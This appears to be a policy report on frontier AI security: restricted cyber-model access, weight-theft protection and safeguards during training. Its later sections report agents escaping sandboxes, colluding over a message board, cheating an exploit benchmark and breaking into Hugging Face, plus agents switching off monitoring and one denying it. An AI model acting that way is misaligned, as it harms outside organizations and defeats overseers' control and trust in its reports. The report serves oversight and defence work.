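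| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None; the US government takes part |

All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. Applicants must secure their own accounts, for instance by replacing access keys at least every seven days, because a criminal who hijacks a vetted account gets the same abilities as its owner. For the upper two tiers, organizations must run background checks on their staff and prove that they do this kind of work. A small security firm can qualify with certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Approval normally covers only work on the organization's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission,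 and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly.

OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber tools. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that the company offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that in September OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. The company planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak. It also warned that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly stop tasks unrelated to security.

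Under these programs, private companies decide which defenders get the best tools, and governments can overrule them. In 2026, a US export control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations with the government's approval. A hospital or foreign agency that builds its defenses around a restricted model therefore risks losing it at short notice.

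### How long the head start lasts

Restricted release gives defenders a head start only until someone offers a similar model without safeguards. That model is most likely to be open-weight, so the lag between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones is a rough measure of how much time defenders have.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier on its index of general capability. The gap was eight index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier and later estimates, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another based on outside data.

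| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

For its July estimate, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated network attacks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. The lag behind closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured in 2025. A long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about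 $46, compared with $85 for the closed model.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. But AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

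A lag of four to seven months from the April announcement would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of forecast because it can't tell from its data whether open models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

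Defenders can fix a single flaw within a four-month lag. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, although this average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched. By convention, the finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, which is also shorter than the lag. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch before disclosing the flaw, so that users have time to install it.

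Anthropic estimated that its scans up to May had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. Even if maintainers produced all 75 patches in the six and a half weeks after the April launch, patching the rest at that pace would take more than six years. The pace should rise as more reports reach maintainers, but it would have to rise more than tenfold to clear the backlog within seven months. Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker and generally available model. A better model for finding flaws doesn't remove the main shortage, which is of people who can check, write and install fixes.

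AI is also shortening the time users have to install a fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The convention of waiting 45 days after a patch assumes that attackers need time to learn from the patch. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organizations expect attackers using AI to outpace many defenders in the near term.

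Anthropic also used up much of the head start by widening access slowly. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview from launch, but Anthropic did not add Mythos models to its broader verification program until October, six months later, which is about as long as the open-weight lag. Large software companies got most of the benefit, which also protects the many people who use their products. But organizations with few security staff had little time to use the model before an open-weight equivalent could appear.

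### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer. It is a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She presents it as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

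Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model at any moment and a fixed level of ability. Building the best model gets more expensive each year, so governments can hope to track the few companies that do it. But once a developer reaches a given ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Controls on a fixed ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

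She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier. Forecasting depends on progress being predictable. Because Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's trend for cyber abilities, defenders who planned by that trend would have had less time than they expected.

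The buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. For cybersecurity, Toner proposes training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she lists screening synthetic DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. She offers these as examples, not expert recommendations. She admits that the approach could fail if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking.

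*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case, arguing that adaptation is a necessary complement to measures that change what AI models can do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and prioritize society's defenses over restrictions on models. They argue that withholding models gains a few months at most, and that a defense that depends on a single chokepoint can fail after one technical advance. As a precedent, they cite fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people can't match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defense.

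The precedent of fuzzers is encouraging but imperfect. Unlike a fuzzer, Mythos Preview can write an attack as well as find the flaw, and an attacker needs only one flaw that a defender hasn't fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, that the transition won't be smooth, and that governments have done little so far to strengthen their defenses. If hospitals need years to improve their security, a few months are worth more to them than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies.

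The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes such systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who know how to use such a model and most hospitals don't.

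Kapoor and Narayanan are most persuasive about how to use the delay. Restricting a model achieves little if defenders spend the time waiting, and paying people to check and install patches would probably help more than giving the same overworked maintainers a longer list of flaws. But the developer's safeguards are still necessary, because without them the buffer would end on the day of release.

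Those safeguards have to last longer in biology than in software, because a patch can reach millions of machines in days, while vaccines take longer to distribute and factories and stockpiles take years to build. One reason to offer biologists restricted access to a powerful model is that they may help develop better drugs and tests. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment and master laboratory skills, so governments can start screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials now, before any particular model reaches the threshold.

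## Protecting model weights from theft

None of the safeguards against misuse protect a stolen copy of a model, which matters a great deal in biology. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that attackers would mostly need a model's help over a long project with many exchanges, so filters and monitoring have repeated chances to interrupt them. With a stolen copy, attackers can ask unlimited questions without any filters or monitoring.

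A developer can retrain a classifier within days or weeks of learning about a new way to bypass it, but can't fix a stolen copy of the model. The developer therefore has to secure the weights before training makes them dangerous.

### Why weight security takes so long to build

Anthropic planned for thieves who could infect or steal an employee's laptop, tamper with software from its suppliers, break into an office, coerce staff, or attack its cloud servers. Once inside, they would try to extend their access until they reached the weights, and then move the weights out.

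To block these routes, a developer has to change things that much of the company depends on. Researchers who train a model work with its weights constantly, so a developer that restricts their access has to build new tools that let them do the same work without it. Developers also use software from many outside suppliers and have to check or replace each component. Hardware takes even longer to secure. A developer can't add most security features to a finished chip, and cutting an existing data center off from the internet would disrupt research and customer service.

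Anthropic's publications give a rough idea of how long this work takes. In July 2023, its *Frontier model security* recommended practices that the company was already introducing. It also discussed two-party control, which requires a second person to approve access to the weights. Anthropic listed that control among its main improvements in May 2025, 22 months later. The work probably took less time than that, since none of the company's models had yet needed the higher standard, but it clearly took more than a few weeks.

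Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed lead time for security upgrades in one area, automated research. The company aimed to have its next security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time its models could do the two-to-eight-hour software tasks that it used as an early checkpoint for that capability.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out a scale of security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. In the table below, the examples for levels 2 and 3 come from Anthropic's standards.

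| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords and prompt software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Security keys, supplier reviews, visitor logs, separate network segments |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two-party control, approved software only, decoys that reveal intruders |
| 4 | The most capable state hackers in their ordinary operations | Very few copies of the weights, encryption even while chips are using them |
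| 5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority | Completely isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, strict limits on physical access |

To show that it has reached a level, a developer needs evidence that skilled people tried to steal the weights and failed. A completed checklist isn't enough, because the levels describe attackers.

Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard, which should stop most opportunistic attackers, corresponds roughly to level 2. Its ASL-3 standard comes close to level 3, with an important exception for insiders. Google DeepMind recommends only level 2 for models that could help with weapons, whereas Anthropic applies ASL-3 to them. Both companies recommend about level 4 for models that fully automate AI research. Neither recommends level 5 for any model, although a state would have good reason to make stealing a model that fully automates AI research a top priority.

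### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

For ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, an employee must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. In the most sensitive code, some changes need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically.

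Anthropic considers another control more experimental, which is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This uses the size of the weights against the thief. Suppose that they take up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in

8,000 / 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, stealing a terabyte of weights takes more than nine days, and the security team has a good chance of noticing. That connection can still send customers 250 text answers a second, at 5 kilobytes each. But a cluster that sends 25,000 answers a second needs 100 times as much bandwidth, which would let a thief finish in a little over two hours. The limit therefore works best where few people use the model.

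In May 2025 Anthropic said its limits were preliminary and that it expected to lower them over time. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The company had 5.2% of its employees in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it expected the standard to require.

The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-day flaws. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make those attackers much more dangerous.

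This exclusion may already be out of date. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was writing exploits for zero-day flaws at low cost. As comparable models spread, many more groups may be able to carry out attacks that only about ten could in 2025. Some of these groups might lack the expertise to make a biological weapon, so a stolen model would help them a great deal.

### The change of May 2025

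On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the security standard had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all insiders working for a state, and also "sophisticated" insiders, defined as employees who had continuous access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

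Anthropic argued that models at this level didn't warrant protection against either group. The biological threshold concerns large numbers of people with basic training gaining access to a model without safeguards. One employee stealing the weights for a rival company would not give that many people access unless the weights then spread. The same security standard applied to models able to do an entry-level researcher's job, but Anthropic held that the main dangers of such models did not depend on theft.

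Critics objected to both the substance and the timing. Anthropic had not said how many employees could reach "systems that process model weights", and the phrase might include much of the technical staff if it covered everyone who worked with the weights directly. Outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may therefore be unable to stop organized criminals, whom the standard still covered.

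They also doubted that a theft would stay contained. As models become more valuable, more people have a reason to steal and resell them, and a thief can later improve a stolen model with better tools. The standard had to last until models reached the next threshold, when they would be considerably more dangerous than the first ones it protected.

The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic was about to miss its own standard and lowered it to avoid doing so. The policy required a company without adequate security to find an equivalent temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, or to delete them. The suspicion is reasonable because the change came so close to the launch, but the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic could have met the older standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

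The standard still covers criminals who use an employee's login, and two-party control means that one stolen account isn't enough to take the weights, so the objection about hijacked accounts is weaker than it looks. Two-party control is less effective against two colluding employees, or one who persuades a busy colleague to approve a false request. Anthropic's argument is fairly good when the threat is amateurs making known weapons. It is much weaker for automated research, where the most likely thief is a rival developer or a state that could use a single copy to speed up its own work.

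### Whether cloud companies count as insiders

Anthropic also runs its models in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka pointed out that the standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams. He argued that such a team at one of these companies could get physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights if a senior executive supported it.

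Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment, and later said that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern. His colleague Holden Karnofsky read "insiders" as including people at partner companies, so executives there would fall under the exclusion. Habryka, who had understood the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Karnofsky doubted the larger figure because he had in mind people with authorized access to the weights, but he couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to *systems* instead.

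Habryka thought a theft of this kind was unlikely, and put the chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He also thought Anthropic's security promises had been unrealistically ambitious from the start. Karnofsky considered the scenario largely irrelevant to the danger from small terrorist groups. They disagreed mainly about what Anthropic had promised, which shows how hard it is to hold a company to a security standard when even its own staff are unsure whom an exclusion covers.

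### Security at the end of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that when AI can automate research, developers protect their models even from malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This is far stricter than the 2025 standard, which didn't cover threats from ordinary engineers who worked with the weights. However, it is one of the industry recommendations that Anthropic has not promised to follow on its own.

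Anthropic's plan, which summarizes goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, includes "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional defenses against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders. Both goals are now due because Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

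Anthropic gave its fullest recent account of its security work the same month, when it postponed its next pre-training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. This would also protect its algorithmic secrets, the methods it uses to train models. A thief with those methods and enough chips could build a similar model without stealing the weights. Amodei said no security incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

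The more than 18,000 internal security issues that Anthropic fixed are harder to interpret. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI was finding across the industry. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. That is about 645 for each of the roughly 200 members, so Anthropic's total looks high. But only some partners supplied figures, and a "security issue" may be less serious than a verified flaw.

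A large number of repairs is encouraging, but it also means the systems had many problems beforehand. Many of these problems may have existed while Anthropic was already running models under ASL-3. The total doesn't show how many were serious or whether any would have helped a thief reach the weights.

Outsiders have checked parts of this work. By May 2025, Anthropic held several standard security certifications, some of which required audits, and outside auditors had reviewed the design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also hires specialists to attack its systems. Certifications show that a company has and follows certain procedures, but not that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 report summarizes the auditors' findings but does not publish them, and the company itself wrote the account of November 2026.

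Embedded evaluators could eventually provide a better check. Amodei writes that they have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi reports that, partly to protect intellectual property, developers have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. Giving more outsiders access is also a security risk, because each additional person who can see sensitive systems is another potential thief or target.

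Independent estimates of the industry's level are informal. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. They added that companies don't state their levels publicly. The new clusters may have moved Anthropic closer to level 4, but the company has not claimed to have reached it.

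### Whether a company can stop a determined state

The wait for level 5 could be very long. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it could take five years of research and development and massive investment. Using the earlier formula with a lead time of 60 months and a doubling time of seven months, a developer would have to start when its models were at

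1 / 2^(60/7) ≈ 1/380 of the threshold.

If the threshold were 40-hour tasks, work would have to start when models could do tasks that take about six minutes. If the length of the tasks models can do doubled every four months, work would have to start when they could do tasks that take about four seconds. No capability test can give a useful warning that early, so developers would have to begin level 5 work without waiting for any model to approach a threshold.

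The same post argues that governments will probably have to be involved. A state can recruit or threaten employees, intercept equipment on its way to a data center, and keep trying for years. A company can't investigate its staff as an intelligence service can, and it often won't know which of its suppliers a foreign government has compromised. The company also pays for all of its defenses, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so it has too little incentive to invest in them.

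That argument is convincing for level 5, though nobody has proved that a company would fail. AI can help defenders find flaws and replace unsafe software, as it is doing at Anthropic, but attackers can use it too, and it doesn't stop a state from bribing an engineer. A government that helps guard the weights may also gain control over who uses them, and foreign customers and partners might trust the developer less.

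For level 4, the claim that companies need a government is less certain. A rich company can restrict its clusters, keep fewer copies of the weights and control its staff more tightly. These measures are worth having even if a determined state could eventually get through, because they make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect. Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If so, defenses that delay a theft by a year would deny a Chinese rival most of the advantage of stealing that model. The developer would then have to protect the next model just as well.

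A company may therefore have to stop development to follow a rule that requires protection against the most capable states *before* a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had such a rule. If the pace of AI progress doubled, the company would need at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states, and it expected it might need more. Anthropic never defined the ASL-4 standard in detail, and it dropped the rule in February 2026, nine months before declaring that it had met a similar threshold. If the rule had still applied that November, Anthropic would have had to either have security that could stop theft by states or restrict its models and further training.

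Developers and governments could make such a rule workable by requiring level 4 at the threshold and accepting some remaining risk from states, which is close to what Anthropic now recommends. Governments could also build or certify secure data centers that any qualifying developer may use, so that no company has to pay for level 5 alone. A third option is to reduce the number of states that developers have to defend against. Anthropic suggests that companies and countries bound by a credible safety agreement would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That would lower the security required, but the agreement would have to be in place and trusted before the models were worth stealing.

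## Safeguards during training and internal use

Secure storage protects a model's weights from theft, but a model can also do damage from inside the developer's systems. During reinforcement learning, it practices tasks by running code and using tools, often as many agents at once. Testers then measure its most dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide them. Employees may start using it for real work soon afterwards. A gate at release comes after all of this and never applies to a research model the company doesn't plan to release.

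In mid-2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required full safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, was at the High level in cybersecurity, so most safeguards were due only before release or large-scale internal use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July, describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

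### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies one of them, Internal Model 1, as the main cause of the later attack. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of its training tasks ran in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The agents got around both restrictions through an internal software package service, which they also turned into a message board.

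| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first message for other agents | No response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | A team saw messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant they were |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
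| July 4–8 | Overloaded the service, then restored the message board after OpenAI's repairs | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 9–12 | Broke into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 13–19 | Gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI | An alarm on July 19 led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, and a day later it connected them with the attack |

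In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' systems for solutions. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of these agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

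Greenblatt (2026), of the non-profit Redwood Research, and two METR staff members investigated the agents' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, during which the team reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI decided which week counted as the incident, so the outside review dealt much less with May and June, when the company missed its first warnings.

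The number of agents made containment much harder. If each had only a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would find it was

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%,

and the message board let that agent tell the others. Some agents did refuse to take part and called the attack unethical. Another recognized that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, paused, and went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Scruples of this kind are worth having, but 500 agents that stay out of an attack do not prevent 700 others from carrying it out.

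OpenAI found more cases when it reviewed its models' activity more widely. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* adds that Claude took unintended actions on some US government websites, and that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems. The incidents Anthropic disclosed were much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but they make it unlikely that the problem was one company's badly built sandbox.

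### Which protections were missing

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure of the incident that it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. It also ran the tests without the standing instructions and control software used in its products. When it later repeated the evaluation with those from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Testers can't use the product version to measure maximum ability, because its refusals would lower the score. But they could probably keep instructions about which systems are off limits, since these restrict where a model may attack, not how well it can do so.

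These evaluations also lacked monitoring, although OpenAI already had other models reading the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching exactly this behavior.

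An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The agents first reached the internet 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face, and a team at OpenAI noticed within days. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the June 27 alarm, which came two weeks before the breach. OpenAI had enough time to prevent the attack, but it lacked clear rules on who had to be told and who could stop a run. It has since conceded that some early signals should have triggered a response.

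### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI first stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and restricted researchers' access to it. On August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity, it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

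OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company used the time to harden its research environments, attack them in tests, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer while OpenAI ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved. That run started on August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that researchers could not proceed until their runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

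In the new monitoring, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol.

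OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. A company with a fixed amount of computing power for both can therefore do about 83% (1/1.2) as much work, so a job that would have taken ten weeks takes twelve. This slowdown is substantial for a company in a race, but small compared with stopping altogether.

The pauses slowed OpenAI as a whole less than they slowed Astra. In the week after the August restrictions, computing power for Astra-class models fell by about 59%, but computing power for other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the decline. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may only move research elsewhere. Such a pause still protects outsiders from the paused model, but it does much less to lengthen the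 doubling time, so it gives developers little extra time to prepare for the next threshold.

### The September pause and training offline

On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach a chatbot on the internet. It was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post, but failed. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down about two and a half hours later, although the August rules gave them 30 minutes.

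OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and used teams of its own agents to search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, the company said in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents from the underlying computers, and ways to communicate without permission. OpenAI fixed many of these and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. It never resumed training the model that had reached the chatbot, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

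OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. The models learn to browse and search in an "offline world" of saved web pages. Before each frontier run, OpenAI simulates an attack on the training environment. Anthropic cut internet access for its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy in October.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that disconnecting data centers from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. He doubted that the safety benefit was worth the burden for a company acting alone, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recounts. OpenAI avoided much of this burden by isolating only the models from the internet. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, and the infrastructure keeps the outside connections it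 needs to operate. The compromise is sensible, but the next model may learn to use any of the remaining connections.

Training offline also doesn't protect a company when it uses its models internally. In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary programming work for employees. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring software and then denied having done so. OpenAI reported that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. An agent that maintains a company's software needs access to real systems, so restricting it to a copy of the web isn't an option.

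### What METR and Redwood found

METR and Redwood Research published a separate review on October 22. Each had sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to find out how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could evade the monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and could question some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

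The evaluators also estimated that only about 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the other 6 to 25%. These figures describe the monitoring system on July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the repairs.

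OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. This was less transparent than the August investigation, when METR could state that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood called this review a pilot and expect more transparency next time.

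On November 9, OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model produces more output only after checking with Control Room that the job may continue. If a person or a monitor orders the job to stop, output ends within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that all requests fail if Control Room breaks down, so an outage can't leave the models running unchecked.

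Control Room would have removed one cause of the September delay, because stopping a job no longer depends on the researchers' own code. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order, and in September staff spent much of the two and a half hours unsure whether to give it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped work. Those numbers would help show whether staff use it when in doubt.

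### Safety cases and the three stages

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat them as arguments that a system is safe enough to *deploy*. OpenAI applies them earlier, while the model is still changing. Unlike an aircraft maker's case for a finished design, a case for a training run has to cover abilities that the model will acquire during the run.

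OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on September 29, during the pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what they recommend:

- checking training tasks so that models aren't rewarded for cheating
- attacking the sandboxes with intermediate versions of the model in training
- keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- tracking how often models recognize tests, with limits that block further progress
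- monitoring live, with an automatic pause before an agent can do harm

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Six weeks later, it required a safety case for every agentic research job. Six weeks is little time to write rigorous arguments, so many of these safety cases are probably brief or cover several jobs at once.

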